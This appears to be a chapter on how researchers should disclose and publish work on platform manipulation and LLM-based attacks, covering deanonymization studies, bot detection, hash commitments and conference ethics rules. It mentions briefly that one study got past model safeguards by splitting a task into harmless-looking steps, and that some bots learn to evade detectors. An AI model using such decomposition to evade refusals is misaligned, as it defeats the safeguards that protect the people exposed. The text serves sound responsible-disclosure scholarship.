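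The next month, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) attacked the same interviews with their own tools and identified 9 of the 33 scientists they targeted. They didn't need Li's method of splitting the task into harmless-looking steps to get past the safeguards. Withholding the tools therefore delayed a skilled team by a few weeks at most.

The team's success is good evidence that experts could reproduce the attack without the code, but little evidence that anyone else could, because the team included specialists in attacks on AI systems and privacy. They had also read Li's paper, so they hadn't discovered the attack independently. Publishing the idea may have saved them much more time than publishing the code would have.

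AI agents can identify users of social platforms even after names and links have been removed from their profiles. In one study, agents correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News this way. All of these users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so the test exposed nobody who was trying to stay anonymous. People who hide their identities carefully would probably be harder to identify.

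Lermen and colleagues gave much the same defence as Li, but distinguished better between people who can already carry out the attack and people who can't. They think any moderately sophisticated attacker can already do it, and that future models will bring it within reach of nearly everyone. They therefore published their findings, to give platforms and users time to respond while the attack still takes some effort. They withheld their code because releasing it would "needlessly make it trivial" to try the attack on truly anonymous profiles, even for people who can't yet do it.

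They did publish how much each stage of one version of their attack contributed to its success. This probably helps an attacker more than the overall success rate does, because it shows which stage deserves the most effort. It also helps defenders decide which stage to disrupt, so withholding it wouldn't obviously have been better.

Evidence that attackers already use a method is a stronger reason to publish research on it than evidence that the method is easy. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can use posts on public platforms to influence which sources AI search tools cite. The paper defends publication partly by pointing to companies and account sellers that already support this kind of manipulation. Would-be manipulators can already buy or observe the know-how, and defenders need the measurements to decide what to fix first. The researchers still withheld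 their content templates and other tools, which is consistent with this defense because releasing them for free would help even spammers who can already buy such tools.

A researcher who argues that attackers can already carry out an attack should say which attackers can do so and what the evidence is. A market for the method or traces of real attacks are good evidence, and replication by another team is also useful. The claim that someone could have thought of the attack is very weak evidence, since that is true of almost every attack. Even good evidence rarely justifies publishing code. If attackers already have their own tools, publishing another does little extra harm, but it still needs to have some benefit.

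### Gated access, delay and release to defenders

Researchers can withhold material from the public and still share it with other researchers. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) sorts 1,554 prompts by whether they ask an AI model for a working cyberweapon or only for security knowledge. Under the release plan, the code will be public, and "bona fide researchers" will be able to request the prompts through a restricted page on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face. The maintainers of the four collections the prompts came from get 14 days to review the plan before anyone receives access.

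All of these prompts came from earlier public collections, so restricting access can't keep them from a determined attacker. It withholds only the sorting, which is a small benefit because an attacker then has to search through thousands of prompts for the useful ones. Restricting access works much better for material that exists nowhere else, such as a trained bot or the full list of accounts in an unpublished influence network.

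Someone also has to manage access to the restricted material, perhaps for years after the project's funding ends. They must decide who counts as a bona fide researcher, and they may be tempted to refuse access to a critic. A university library or data archive would be better suited to this than the researchers, because it lasts longer and has less at stake in the findings.

Delaying publication helps when something will change during the wait. In the invented example, suppose the platform's fix blocks 95% of attempts. The added harm from publishing the code then falls from 200 to 20. Publication can no longer speed up the fix, so any benefit must come from something else, perhaps from helping engineers at other platforms test their own systems. Before publishing, the researcher should check that those platforms have fixed the weakness too.

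Release to defenders means giving the dangerous part of the work only to those who can use it for protection, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI also planned to release a similar model to only a few companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Limiting release this way is usually easy for an attack on one social platform, because only one company can fix the flaw.

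Private disclosure is harder when thousands of people need to defend against an attack, because a researcher can't contact them all. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) examines AI agents that people install and run themselves, and its researchers published every attack they had tested. They judged that this would strengthen security more than it would help adversaries, since anyone responsible for such an agent could use the attacks to check it. The same reasoning might apply to Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independently managed servers, but not to Instagram, which only Meta can repair.

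### Proving a finding without revealing it

A researcher who waits may worry that somebody else will publish first, or that the platform will later deny having known about the problem. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, can help with both. The same file always gives the same string, but even a tiny change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file or find a second file that produces the same string.

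A researcher can publicly post a hash of the report, then publish the report itself months later, after the platform has fixed the flaw. Anyone can then check that the report's hash matches the earlier one, which shows that the researcher had exactly this report when they posted the hash.

This is unsafe if the file is easy to guess. Someone who wanted to reverse the hash of a phone number could compute the hashes of all possible phone numbers and look for a match. The solution is to add a long random string before computing the hash:

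commitment = H(random string + file)

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining the two. The researcher keeps the random string secret until revealing the file, because an attacker can't test guesses without it. Li could have made a separate commitment for each of the six matches, then shown one interviewee the proof of their own match without exposing the other five.

Anthropic uses commitments on a large scale for the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026, the public ledger on its dashboard contained 7,349 hashes (Anthropic, 2026). The ledger shows only a hash and a date for each flaw until Anthropic reports the flaw to the project's maintainers. Anthropic then adds the status and severity, and names the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for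 only 629, so naming the projects early would have pointed attackers to thousands of unpatched flaws.

A hash proves only that a file existed, not that its findings are true. Anthropic notes that the dates it gives for its hashes come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. A researcher who expects a dispute should therefore post the hash somewhere that records the time independently. They should also send the report to the platform that day and keep the receipt, because a hash can't show that anyone received it.

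Someone could also cheat by posting hashes of a hundred conflicting claims and later revealing only the one that turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder to hide by keeping withdrawn entries in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. A researcher who posts only one or two hashes is less open to this suspicion.

### What withholding costs other researchers

Other researchers may be unable to repeat a study without its code or data. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on protecting openly released AI models from people who try to remove their safety training, is unusually explicit about this. Its release plan includes the code for training and testing, hashed lists of the data, and the individual scores behind its statistics. The plan excludes the trained models and the dangerous text, and restricts the full scoring instructions to vetted researchers. The paper states that the public code alone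 can't reproduce the training runs or the judgements about what the models wrote.

A reader could use the scores to catch a mistake in the averages, and a vetted researcher could use the hashes to confirm that the restricted files are the ones used in the study. But anyone without access would have to trust that the scores describe the models' answers correctly, and scoring is the step where a biased or careless team could do the most damage.

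When Lermen and colleagues repeated Li's attack under these conditions, they confirmed that AI agents can identify interviewees, but they couldn't confirm Li's six matches. They used their own tools, so a mistake in Li's code can't explain their result. They judged that they had found 50% more matches than Li, but they also tried more interviews, so the two success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 25%. They admitted that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either experiment.

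For the interviews, withholding the names was clearly justified despite this drawback. For less sensitive material, a good compromise would be to let one independent team inspect everything and publish its findings. In the Zurich case, such a team could have examined the posts missing from the analysis without putting any users' messages online.

### Publishing how to detect fake accounts

Publishing a way to detect bots can also help attackers, because bot operators can read the paper and change whatever gave their bots away. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) describes an arms race in which researchers develop a new method, bot makers adapt, and researchers respond again. According to *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026), some bots can now learn by themselves to evade known detectors.

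Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, had to decide what to publish and what to withhold after finding a network of Twitter accounts that seemed to use ChatGPT. They had searched for the phrase "as an AI language model", which ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. Careless operators had let their bots post such refusals. The search found 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100, about three-quarters were probably people quoting ChatGPT. The researchers then noticed that many of the bot-like accounts linked to the same three suspicious websites. They found 1,140 accounts that did so and called the network fox8 after one of the sites.

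The researchers named the phrase and the websites in the paper and put the account data online. They expected future operators to filter out the phrase, which would take almost no effort. They also suggested another phrase to search for, which helps other researchers but also helps operators see what else to filter. The harm was probably small, because Twitter users had already been searching for the first phrase. The researchers thanked two of those users for the idea.

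The links between the accounts were a better signal. The bots followed each other, replied to each other and promoted the same websites. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a summary by the researchers' own centre, the Observatory on Social Media, notes that this coordination revealed the accounts when tools for recognising AI-written text did not. An operator could hide it only by making the accounts cooperate less, which would defeat much of their purpose. Publishing a signal like this therefore does much less damage than publishing a phrase that any filter can remove.

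Yang and Menczer also published where detectors failed. An established bot-detection tool caught almost none of the fox8 accounts. A method based on OpenAI's text classifier did well on their test data but flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. When the researchers checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Bot operators might find these failures reassuring, but publishing them was right because otherwise a platform or journalist might have used the second method to accuse hundreds of real people of being bots.

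The researchers handled the timing less well. According to *Scientists found over 1,000 AI bots on X stealing selfies* (2023), they hadn't told X (formerly Twitter) about the accounts before they published. X reportedly took the accounts down afterwards. Publishing first gave the operators as much warning as the platform. If X had received the list even a few days earlier, it could have looked for related accounts that the three websites didn't reveal, before the operators could abandon them.

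The list also posed a risk to the real people whose stolen selfies the bots used, because someone who recognised a photo might have blamed the person in it. Researchers who publish account lists can reduce this risk by leaving out the pictures and offering a way to correct mistakes.

Three years later, X itself described its fight against fake accounts as it happened. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reported that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the removal in July 2026 of 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. In posts over about a day, collected in Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, Bier explained that most of the accounts were posting about AI to attract followers and then paid promotion deals.

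In his posts, Bier gave the number of accounts, the spammers' motive and X's response time, which was now 12 to 18 hours. He also revealed that X had just blocked a method based on Grok, its own AI model, but he didn't say how X had recognised the method. The spammers who used it would have noticed the block anyway. Other spammers may have learned not to try it, which doesn't harm X.

One spammer changed methods 40 times in six months, or about once every four and a half days, each time after X blocked the previous method. Nobody had published the signals X used to detect the accounts. Keeping signals secret delays someone this persistent by days rather than months, because they can infer from a block that something gave the accounts away. Publishing the exact signal would still spare them the work of guessing it, and would help lazier spammers who might otherwise have given up.

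The drawback, as with Meta's and Anthropic's reports, is that outsiders can't check how many of the 42,000 accounts belonged to real people. One user said their account was wrongly flagged as spam and that X restored it about 12 hours after a request for review. X could publish how many people appeal and how often they succeed without revealing any detection signals. Researchers can similarly report how often their detector wrongly flags real users, while giving the exact signals only to platforms.

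A defence that works even when attackers know about it avoids much of this dilemma. In October 2026, X began checking whether a human is running a suspect account (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). Spammers could still pay people to pass the check and then return the accounts to their bots, but that would raise the cost of every account, even if they knew how X had identified it as suspect.

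## Meeting the rules of conferences and journals

Conferences and journals can reject a paper because the researchers did not warn the affected company or did not share their code.

### How often researchers report disclosure

Koch and colleagues compared what venues ask for with what researchers do. They read the submission rules in the calls for papers of ten leading security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026. Most of the calls had no specific disclosure requirement, and none explicitly mentioned disclosing privacy problems. Even the calls for PETS, a privacy conference, never mentioned disclosure.

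The researchers then searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the same conferences. A privacy paper had to mention a privacy law (the EU's GDPR or California's CCPA) and some form of the word "violate". A security paper had to mention "vulnerability" and some form of "detect". The researchers included all 19 suitable privacy papers. There were many more security papers, so for each year they grouped the conferences by disclosure policy and drew one paper at random from each group, which gave them 23.

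| Disclosure reported in the paper | Security papers | Privacy papers |
|---|---|---|
| To all responsible parties | 16 | 4 |
| To some of them | 1 | 3 |
| None | 6 | 12 |

If researchers in both fields were equally likely to disclose fully, a gap this large would turn up in only about one sample in 400, so chance is a poor explanation. The choice of papers is a bigger problem. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that searching for the names of privacy laws finds mostly studies of legal compliance. Researchers may disclose other privacy problems more often. Some teams may also have told a company without mentioning it in the paper. Koch and colleagues think this is unlikely because other privacy papers report disclosures, but those papers show only that some teams mention them.

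The norm of disclosure in security may be stronger than it looks from the figure of 16 out of 23, because two of the six security papers without a disclosure explained why they had none. In one case, the newest version of the software had already fixed every flaw, and in the other, the people responsible were anonymous users of a blockchain.

Koch and colleagues doubt that privacy researchers should simply adopt the security rule. Security researchers assume somebody will abuse an unfixed flaw, but a website can break a privacy law without hurting anyone. Companies might also take less care over privacy if they could count on researchers to warn them. Some reviewers already treat the public identifiers for software flaws as a sign of important research, and a broader duty to disclose could lead them to reward whatever is easiest to report.

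### Is manipulation research more like security or privacy?

Research on manipulating platforms resembles security research in its potential for harm. People already sell fake accounts and fake trends, so a reviewer can reasonably assume that somebody will exploit an unfixed weakness. Reviewers therefore have good reason to expect researchers to report the weakness to the platform.

The next steps are often more like those in privacy research, because the evidence may be inconclusive and there may be nothing to fix. Researchers also differ in how they handle disclosure. Elmas and colleagues notified Twitter twice about fake trends on the platform, while Yang and Menczer published their list of bots without telling X first.

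A sensible rule would therefore require researchers to notify the platform, as in security research, but give them more freedom to decide how long to wait and whom else to tell. Reviewers shouldn't expect a bug bounty or a CVE number as proof that the work matters. Meta's bug bounty program excludes spam, and WhatsApp didn't assign a CVE even for its missing rate limits.

### What the venues require

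USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and NDSS, which covers networks and distributed systems, are three leading security conferences that have published their rules for 2027. In AI, NeurIPS (2026) is a large machine-learning conference, and ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for language-processing conferences. In the table, disclosing a flaw means reporting it to someone who can fix it, rather than publishing it.

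| Venue | Ethics statement | Disclosure | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | "Strongly encouraged" | Points to its 2026 guidelines, which expect it "as soon as they are discovered" | Required, with exceptions |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Required field on the submission form | "No later than the rebuttal deadline" | "Strongly encouraged" |
| NDSS | Optional | "Report or at least discuss their plan" for high-impact flaws | "Strongly encouraged" |
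| NeurIPS | Required checklist | Follow "the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners" | Code encouraged, enough information to reproduce the results expected |
| ACL Rolling Review | Required checklist | No question about it | Questions about licences, privacy and documentation |

USENIX Security had the most detailed ethics rules in 2026. It asked authors for a stakeholder-based analysis, which lists everyone the work may affect and how. For a study of faked trends, the list would include the people who saw the trends, the owners of hijacked accounts, the platform, and the researchers, who might be sued. Authors had to describe the harms they had reduced and those that remained. They also had to justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it.

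The guidelines suggest starting from the four principles of the Menlo Report, a 2012 ethical framework for research on information technology. Beneficence involves weighing harms against benefits. Respect for persons includes people's right to consent, and justice concerns who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits. The fourth is respect for law and public interest.

These principles can conflict. An experiment with hidden bots might teach the public a lot and do little harm to each reader, yet still violate readers' right to consent. USENIX asks authors to explain their choice in such cases and warns that the right choice is sometimes not to do the research or not to publish it.

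For 2027, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional because it expected most papers to need only limited ethical analysis. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and the conference can reject a paper on those grounds. A team that has attacked a live platform would be unwise to leave the appendix out.

Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that when USENIX first made the section mandatory, in 2025, it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. They also interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. More than half said that writing such sections helped them reflect on their work, but two junior researchers admitted to copying the text from other papers or having a language model write it. Because a mandatory section gets everyone to write something, reviewers have to judge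 whether the authors thought about what they wrote.

The IEEE symposium has the clearest rule on timing. Authors must disclose before the deadline for answering the reviewers' comments, and the chairs allow more time only in exceptional cases. The platform doesn't need to have fixed anything by then. However, the symposium publishes papers soon after acceptance, so researchers who are waiting for a fix should consider the publication schedule before they submit. USENIX allows a longer delay. Authors whose final papers are due on 14 January 2027 can ask it to hold them back until 11 August, almost seven months later and more than twice a 90-day deadline.

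NeurIPS leaves more of the decision to the company. Authors who follow the system owner's disclosure procedure may find that it excludes manipulation, as Meta's bounty does, or lets the company forbid publication. The NeurIPS rule works for an ordinary software flaw at a cooperative company. For a platform attack, authors should treat the company's procedure as the first step and, if it produces no result, explain in the paper what they did.

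NeurIPS also asks authors to say whether others could use their work to impersonate public figures or influence political processes. ACL Rolling Review lists disinformation and fake profiles among the risks that authors should discuss, and suggests remedies such as gated release and publishing a defence along with the attack. Authors may answer "No" to a question if they give a reason, and a "No" alone is not grounds for rejection. But none of the questions asks whether authors told the platform, so they could answer every question well for a paper on fake profiles while the company remained unaware of the weakness.

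ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media, is a natural venue for research on manipulation. CySoc, a workshop that follows ICWSM's submission rules, listed the ethics checklist as mandatory in 2026. On the checklist, authors report whether they discussed potential misuse and described precautions such as responsible release and access control. General science journals tend to leave more to their editors. Editors at the Nature journals, for example, can seek outside advice on whether publishing a paper would threaten security, but they make the final decision.

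### How conferences enforce the rules

At the three security conferences, ordinary reviewers flag papers that worry them. According to Hantke and colleagues, one or two members of an ethics committee then examine the paper and question the authors. The committee makes a recommendation, and the conference chairs decide.

This process can miss a problem if the first reviewers are interested only in the technical work. The outcome may also depend on the venue, since one interviewee had seen a top conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. The committee sees a study only after it is finished, when it is too late to protect the people in it. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult a committee before starting their research. At least four senior ones thought this would take too much of the committees' time, and two recalled that an earlier advice service had closed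 because few people used it.

Some conferences have accepted a controversial paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page. Interviewees disagreed about whether this warns other researchers or sets a bad precedent. The statement also doesn't reach people who read a copy that the authors posted elsewhere without it.

### When a conference asks for the attack code

Conferences ask for code and data, which they call artifacts, so that others can check the results. For a platform attack, the artifacts may include a working bot or the messages of people who never agreed to take part. An author can therefore face rejection for withholding material that would be irresponsible to release.

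secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy* warned that in 2026 USENIX would immediately reject any paper that broke its sharing rule, even after accepting it. USENIX allowed exceptions, including for zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that have no fix yet, but authors who used an exception still had to share everything else.

The wording of the exceptions matters for manipulation research. In 2026 USENIX gave the example of withholding an attack method "before defenses are deployed", which suits a flaw that a company will eventually fix. If the attack works by persuading people, there may never be a defense to deploy. The 2027 call lists "adversarial risk" and harm to study subjects as possible reasons for an exception, and does not require the risk to be temporary.

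USENIX still wants reviewers to see the withheld material if possible. Authors can submit it in confidence and state in a required Open Science appendix which parts will stay private. Reviewers then have a chance to check the code, which is better than asking readers to trust it. The *Call for Papers* for AsiaCCS 2027, another security conference, also requires authors to explain why they are not providing artifacts.

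Attack code can leak even when review is confidential. To keep reviewers anonymous, USENIX requires a download link that doesn't track who uses it, so authors might never know if the link leaked. In the second round for 2027, the files must stay available from 29 January to 18 May, more than three and a half months. That risk seems acceptable for analysis code but not for a bot that could start posting the same day. USENIX's 2026 rules told authors to contact the chairs beforehand if in doubt, and anyone with a working attack should do so. They could ask to demonstrate it on a test server.

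NeurIPS gives less guidance on this conflict. It says that models with a high risk of misuse need safeguards on release, but its examples of acceptable reasons for not supplying runnable code are dependence on special hardware or on software that isn't freely available. The list is open-ended, so authors can cite the risk of misuse, but they can't be sure whether reviewers will accept that reason.

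### How to judge an ethics statement

A reviewer should be able to learn from the statement whom the researchers told, when, how the recipients responded, what the researchers are withholding, why, and who can still obtain it. In its 2026 guidelines, USENIX explicitly asked for the recipients and outcomes of any disclosure. In the table below, the middle column shows how researchers could answer each question using the facts of the WhatsApp case. The right-hand column gives answers from an invented statement.

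| Question | Strong statement | Empty statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who was told? | Meta, through its bug bounty programme | "The relevant parties" |
| When? | First report on 5 September 2024; report of successful large-scale collection on 14 April 2025 | "In a timely manner" |
| What did they answer? | Closed the April report as "not applicable", asked for a call on 30 August, and confirmed the fixes with us in early October | Nothing stated |
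| What is withheld? | The account data we collected | "Sensitive details" |
| Why? | It covers 3.5 billion accounts whose owners never agreed to take part | "For ethical reasons" |
| Who may obtain it? | Nobody, because we deleted it | "Available on reasonable request" |

The empty statement makes no claim that could turn out to be false. It would be equally true of a team that worked with the platform for a year and a team that sent one email the night before submitting. The strong statement includes an awkward fact, that Meta at first rejected the report, and gives dates that Meta could contradict if they were wrong.

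Approval from a review board doesn't make up for missing answers. ACM CCS, another leading security conference, told authors in 2026 that approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient". The Zurich team had its university's approval for an experiment but later decided not to publish the results.

A statement can be strong even if the researchers didn't notify everyone. Koch and colleagues quote a paper on consent in Android apps. Its authors "consciously decided not to involve authorities", because a fine might harm the developers, and notified the developers directly instead. A reader may disagree with that choice, but can see the alternative and why they rejected it. Another team reported notifying the 23 companies named in its paper. The number is precise, but a reviewer should ask about the companies the team didn't name.

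Reviewers usually can't check a disclosure with the platform, because they have to keep the submission confidential and don't know who wrote it. The IEEE symposium asks authors to leave out full CVE numbers, which could identify them. Authors can supply the platform's replies with the names removed, then add the identifying details to the final version.

The phrase "available on reasonable request" can mean anything from open access to no access, so the reviewer should ask who will decide requests and what an applicant has to show.
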